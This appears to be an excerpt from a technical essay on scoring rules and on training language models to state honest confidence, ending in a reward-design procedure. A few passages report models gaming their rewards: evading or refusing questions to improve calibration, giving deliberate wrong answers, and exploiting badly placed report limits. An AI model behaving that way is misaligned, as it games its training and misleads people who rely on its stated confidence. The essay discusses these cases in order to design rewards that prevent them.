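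One likely reason, noted in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, is that in this kind of training the model learns only from the confidence values it happens to produce. If it always reports 90% or 95%, it never receives the higher reward that 60% would have earned. The bonus for a correct answer also outweighs the small differences in reward between 90% and 95%. A wrong answer earns −0.81 with a confidence of 90% and −0.90 with 95%, while a correct answer earns about 0.99 with either. Most of an answer's advantage therefore depends on whether it was right. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) adds an optional term to the reward that keeps confidence away from the ends of the scale, but such a term can itself move the best report away from the model's belief.

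The two goals may even conflict. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that they do when a model is overconfident and its more confident answers are more often right. Reinforcing correct answers then also reinforces high confidence, which calibration training is meant to lower. Damani and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that the goals help each other.

*Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents CoCA, a method that trains a model for correct answers and honest confidence at the same time but keeps the two goals separate. The model states its confidence before it answers.

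1. The model writes a group of responses to one question, each with a confidence and an answer.
2. The answer tokens earn 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The confidence tokens earn minus the squared gap between the stated confidence and the group's success rate.
4. The training program computes a separate advantage for each part and applies it only to that part's tokens.

The tokens that produce a wrong answer therefore get no direct reward, however low the stated confidence. When the researchers instead trained for accuracy first and confidence afterward, the model could improve its calibration by refusing or evading questions. With CoCA, Qwen2.5-3B's calibration error on math fell from 0.54 to 0.09. The model had trained only on math problems, but its error on factual questions also fell, from 0.66 to 0.14.

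CoCA divides by the standard deviation, which can push forecasts of single events toward 0% or 100%. This distortion should be smaller in CoCA because the target is a success rate rather than a single outcome. After the division, the update depends mainly on whether that rate was above or below the stated confidence, so the confidence should settle near the median success rate. In a large group, the median is close to the model's true chance of being right.

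## How to choose a rule for honest uncertainty reports

Infinitely many rules are strictly proper. Some researchers choose among them by listing properties that a good score should have and showing that only one rule has them. Others ask what people will do with the reports and derive the rule from that use.

### Arguments for the logarithmic rule

With three or more possible outcomes, the logarithmic rule is the only proper rule whose score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Shuford, Albert and Massengill proved this in 1966. Suppose the score is f(x), where x is that probability. If honesty is optimal, shifting a little probability from one outcome to another cannot raise the expected score, so

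p₁·f′(p₁) = p₂·f′(p₂)

for any two outcomes with beliefs p₁ and p₂. With at least three outcomes, p₁ and p₂ can vary independently. The product x·f′(x) must therefore be constant, which makes f a multiple of ln x plus a constant. With two outcomes, p₂ always equals 1 − p₁, and the quadratic and spherical rules also satisfy the condition. Schlag and colleagues claim that the logarithmic rule is unique in the two-outcome case too, but their derivation overlooks this. For yes/no events, then, this property is no reason to prefer it.

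In an exam, the quadratic and spherical rules can give a lower score to the student who put more probability on the right answer. Suppose one student gives 40% to the right answer and 60% to a single wrong one, while another gives 27% to the right answer and splits the rest evenly among three wrong ones. Under the quadratic rule, the first student scores 0.28 and the second 0.29. Bickel calculated that such reversals would have affected about 6% of his Stanford students on a typical question under the quadratic rule and 8% under the spherical rule. On one question, the figures were 28% and 31%. He expects students to find this unfair, but the quadratic result is defensible because the first student thought a wrong answer more likely than the right one.

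Bickel also points out that the logarithmic rule agrees with the way Bayesians weigh evidence. A forecaster's logarithmic scores add up to the logarithm of the probability they gave to the whole sequence of outcomes. Suppose two events both happen. One forecaster had given them 95% and 28%, and another had given 50% to each. The first gave the pair of outcomes a probability of 26.6% and the second 25%, so someone who had trusted both equally should now trust the first slightly more. The logarithmic rule also ranks the first forecaster higher, but the quadratic rule gives the second a higher total, 1.00 to 0.96. This is a good reason to use the logarithmic rule for comparing forecasters, but it doesn't show whether they reported their beliefs.

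The most disputed property of the logarithmic rule is its unlimited penalty. If both rules are scaled so that certainty in the right answer scores 1 and a 50–50 report scores 0, a report of 99% for the wrong answer scores −5.6 under the logarithmic rule, and a report of 99.9% scores −9.0. Under the quadratic rule, both score about −3, so a forecaster who is wrong loses little more by reporting 99.9% instead of 99%.

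Bickel considers the unlimited penalty a virtue. In his course, a student who gives zero probability to a correct answer must drop or fail the class. Students can protect themselves by choosing a small number in advance to replace any zeros. When students object that an answer is impossible, he asks whether they have ever been sure of something and then been wrong. He adds that no evidence can raise a probability of zero under Bayes' theorem.

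Reinhard Selten objected that the logarithmic rule is too sensitive to small errors in tiny probabilities, and that it gives every mistaken report of zero the same expected score, however large the error. That score is minus infinity whether the true chance is one in a million or one in two. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 0% chance, the forecaster's average score stays at minus infinity no matter how good the later forecasts are, as Merkle and Steyvers note.

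In training, the dispute is mostly about how large the penalty should be, because developers can't use an infinite reward and have to impose some limit. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) gives an example that helps to set that limit. A homeowner who puts the chance of a fire at 1% will pay much more for insurance than one who puts it at 0.01%, but the difference between one in a million and one in ten million affects hardly any decision. Capping the penalty near its value for a one-in-a-million report would therefore lose little in that case.

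### Arguments for the quadratic and spherical rules

Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, proves that only the quadratic rule, up to its scale, has four properties:

- Relabeling the outcomes does not change the score.
- Adding an outcome that has zero probability and does not occur does not change it either.
- Honesty is the only best report.
- Swapping the belief and the report leaves the expected loss unchanged.

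All three standard rules have the first three properties, so the argument depends on the last one, which Selten calls neutrality. For a yes/no event, an agent who believes p but reports r has an expected loss equal to the integral of w(t)(p − t) from r to p, where w is the rule's weight function. If the agent instead believes r and reports p, the expected loss is the integral of w(t)(t − r) over the same range. The two losses are equal for every pair of probabilities only if w is constant, which makes the rule quadratic.

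| Rule (common scale) | Believes 90%, reports 80% | Believes 80%, reports 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.053 | 0.064 |
| Quadratic | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Spherical | 0.028 | 0.025 |

Selten wanted to compare scientific theories that predict probabilities. If one theory predicts 80% and another 90%, neutrality means that the false theory loses the same amount whichever of the two is true. This requirement is reasonable for comparing theories but less compelling for rewarding a model, because a developer may well want the model to lose more for exaggerating its confidence than for understating it.

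In 1979 Daniel Friedman proposed another test, that a rule should reward reports for being close to the agent's belief by some measure of distance. The quadratic and spherical rules pass, and he suspected that the logarithmic rule does not. According to Bickel, Robert Nau replied in 1985 that this requirement is hard to justify.

Bounded payments are a more practical advantage, because no single outcome can ruin a forecaster's average or dominate a round of training, and an experimenter can pay any possible score. The quadratic rule also has the largest minimum weight of any rule with the same payment limits, as an earlier section showed.

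The spherical rule is also bounded, and its incentives are strongest when the outcomes seem equally likely. Levinstein thinks it suits forecasts of rain, since decisions about umbrellas and picnics usually depend on whether the chance is above or below roughly 50%. But its weight at 50% is only 2.8 times its weight at 0% or 100%, and other proper rules concentrate much more on probabilities near 50%. The experiments with people and with language models give no separate reason to choose it.

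### A scoring rule as a sum of decisions

None of these arguments depends on who will use the forecasts. Levinstein starts from a single decision, whether to take an umbrella. Taking it is worth −1 if it rains and −2 if it doesn't. Leaving it at home is worth −4 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. If the chance of rain is x, taking the umbrella is worth x − 2 on average and leaving it is worth −4x, so the person should take it when x is above 40%.

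Compared with the best choice for the weather, carrying an umbrella on a dry day loses 2 points and going without one in the rain loses 3. Carrying one is therefore better when the probability of rain is above 2/(2 + 3), or 40%. These losses define a scoring rule. A report above 40% loses 2 if it stays dry, and any other report loses 3 if it rains. The rule is proper because acting on one's true belief always minimizes expected loss. It is not strictly proper, because reports of 50% and 90% lead to the same action and the same score.

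Now suppose that people with many different thresholds rely on the same report r. If the event does not happen, everyone whose threshold t is below r has acted needlessly. If it does happen, everyone whose threshold is above r has failed to act. Scaling each decision's two costs to t and 1 − t and adding up the losses gives

S0(r) = −∫ t·w(t) dt from 0 to r, and S1(r) = −∫ (1 − t)·w(t) dt from r to 1.

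Here w(t) is how often the threshold t occurs, multiplied by the average stakes. Differentiating the two formulas gives the slope w(r)(y − r), so w is the same weight function as before. The rule is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds has some weight.

In 1989 Mark Schervish proved that essentially every proper rule for a yes/no event has this form. Buja and colleagues trace simpler versions to Shuford and colleagues in 1966 and Savage in 1971, and *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives an accessible proof under some extra assumptions. So choosing a proper rule means choosing how much weight to give each threshold. The quadratic rule suits someone who will be offered a bet on the event at a random price, with every price equally likely. The logarithmic rule suits users with high stakes at thresholds near 0% and 100%.

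### A threshold near 5%

Suppose a hospital uses a model to estimate the chance that a prescription will cause a serious reaction. A pharmacist's check costs $50 and prevents the reaction, which would otherwise cost $1,000. The hospital should therefore order a check when the chance of a reaction is above 5%. If the true chance is 8% and the model reports 2%, the hospital skips the check and loses $30 on average. If the model reports 60% when the true chance is 90%, the hospital loses nothing because it still orders the check.

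A rule with all its weight at 5% would match this decision exactly, but the model would then have no reason to distinguish 6% from 60%. It would also fit badly if the cost of a check changed. A better rule spreads its weight around 5%. Buja and colleagues provide a convenient set of such rules, the beta family, in which

w(r) = r^(α−1) · (1 − r)^(β−1), up to a constant.

Setting α = β = 0 gives the logarithmic rule, and α = β = 1 gives the quadratic rule. Larger equal values concentrate the weight around 50%, and unequal values move it to one side.

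Buja and colleagues suggest centering a Beta(α, β) weight on a threshold c by setting either its average, α/(α + β), or its peak, (α − 1)/(α + β − 2), equal to c. The average and peak can differ a lot when the threshold is small. Beta(1,19) has an average of 5% but peaks at 0%, while Beta(2,20) peaks at 5%.

The table shows how heavily each rule penalizes a six-point error near each end of the scale, as a multiple of that rule's penalty for reporting 47% when the agent believes 53%. The blend combines Beta(2,20) and the quadratic rule in equal parts, after scaling each to a total weight of 1.

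| Rule | Believes 8%, reports 2% | Believes 92%, reports 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Quadratic | 1 | 1 |
| Spherical | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Beta(2,20) | about 11,000 | practically 0 |
| Blend | 8.3 | 1.0 |
| Beta(0,1) | 14 | 0.5 |

The logarithmic rule puts as much emphasis on errors near 95% as on errors near 5%, though the hospital doesn't need the emphasis near 95%. Beta(2,20) goes too far in the other direction and barely rewards accuracy above about 40%. The blend keeps the emphasis near 5% while still rewarding accuracy across the rest of the scale. It is also strictly proper, because any sum of strictly proper rules with positive weights is strictly proper.

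Beta(0,1) is an option when false reassurance is the main danger. For a reported probability r, the score is ln r + 1 − r if the event happens and −r if it does not. The penalty for calling a reaction impossible has no limit if the reaction occurs, while the penalty for a false alarm is at most 1.

### How the rule changes the ranking

Merkle and Steyvers show that forecasters' rankings can depend heavily on which probabilities a scoring rule emphasizes. They scored the same forecasts from ten volunteers under the Brier score, the logarithmic score and Beta(9,3), a rule that emphasizes high probabilities. The volunteer who came first under Beta(9,3) was sixth under the Brier score, and the one who came third under Beta(9,3) was last under the logarithmic score.

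They also asked whether a crowd's average forecast beats its individual members, using 624 people who had each forecast at least eight world events. The average beat 519 of them (83%) under the Brier score, but only 333 (53%) under Beta(0.4, 3.45). That rule heavily penalizes low probabilities for events that happen, and the events were mostly departures from the status quo, such as a change of leader. The average forecast did well when nothing changed but badly when something did. A researcher could find strong or weak evidence for the wisdom of crowds in the same data by switching between strictly proper rules.

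Merkle and Steyvers advise first choosing the ratio c = α/(α + β) based on the costs of the two kinds of mistake, then choosing the sum α + β, which should be larger the more certain those costs are. The sum made little difference to their results when c was between 0.2 and 0.8. It mattered more at more extreme values, so a designer with a threshold near 5% should compare several sums.

### A procedure for designing a reward

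The steps below are for someone training a model to report probabilities. Each is marked as supported by theory, measured results, or both.

1. **State the use (theory).** List who will act on the reports, at what thresholds, and what each kind of mistake costs them. Schervish's result turns this list into a weight function. If the users and their thresholds are unknown, the quadratic rule is a reasonable default because it has no weak spot. The logarithmic rule is better if some users will act on very small risks.

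2. **Choose w, and keep it well above zero wherever reports may fall (theory, with weak measured support).** A model has little incentive to be accurate where w is tiny. The poor calibration of Turtel and colleagues' Beta(8,8) model fits this, but it comes from a single run.

3. **Check the worst penalty (theory).** In the beta family, the penalty for a wrong report of 0% is finite only if α is above zero, and the penalty for a wrong report of 100% only if β is. If either is infinite, the designer has to limit the reports.

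4. **Set the scale and the limits (both).** If the model also earns a bonus for correct answers, the bonus must be large enough to prevent the deliberate wrong answers that Tan and colleagues saw. For a beta rule scaled to a total weight of 1, the minimum is β/(α + β). To limit reports, replace any report below the limit with the limit itself and use the new number whichever outcome occurs. Unlike under Ye and colleagues' limit, a model with a smaller belief then gains nothing by reporting 0%. If people rather than models will earn the score, the payments should also be small compared with their risk tolerance, as Bickel recommends.

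5. **Use an algorithm that keeps the rule proper (both).** In group-relative training, this means not dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores. This step has the strongest support, from the mathematics, a simulation and two separate training experiments.

6. **Train under at least two rules, several times each (measured).** Theory cannot predict which rule a given model will learn from fastest. Turtel and colleagues' repeated runs also varied enough that one run per rule could easily pick the wrong winner.

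7. **Score the models with rules they were not trained on (both).** A model that has found a flaw in its reward, such as a badly placed limit, may look good only under that reward. The most informative check is to calculate each model's average loss at every threshold. If one model has the lower loss at all of them, it wins under every proper rule, because each rule is a weighted sum of these losses. If the curves cross, the users' thresholds should decide.

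8. **Test on cases with known probabilities (measured, in people).** Real outcomes alone cannot show whether a bad forecast came from a wrong belief or a dishonest report. The hospital's developers could describe a box in which 3 of 60 vials are mislabeled and ask for the chance of drawing one of them. Some questions should require a little calculation, since people often repeat a stated probability correctly even when the incentives reward exaggeration, and a model may do the same. The developers also need real cases near the threshold, because a model can handle vials perfectly and still misjudge prescriptions. Among 500 prescriptions with reports close to 5%, about 25 should lead to a reaction if nobody intervenes, and the observed rate would have a standard error of about one percentage point.
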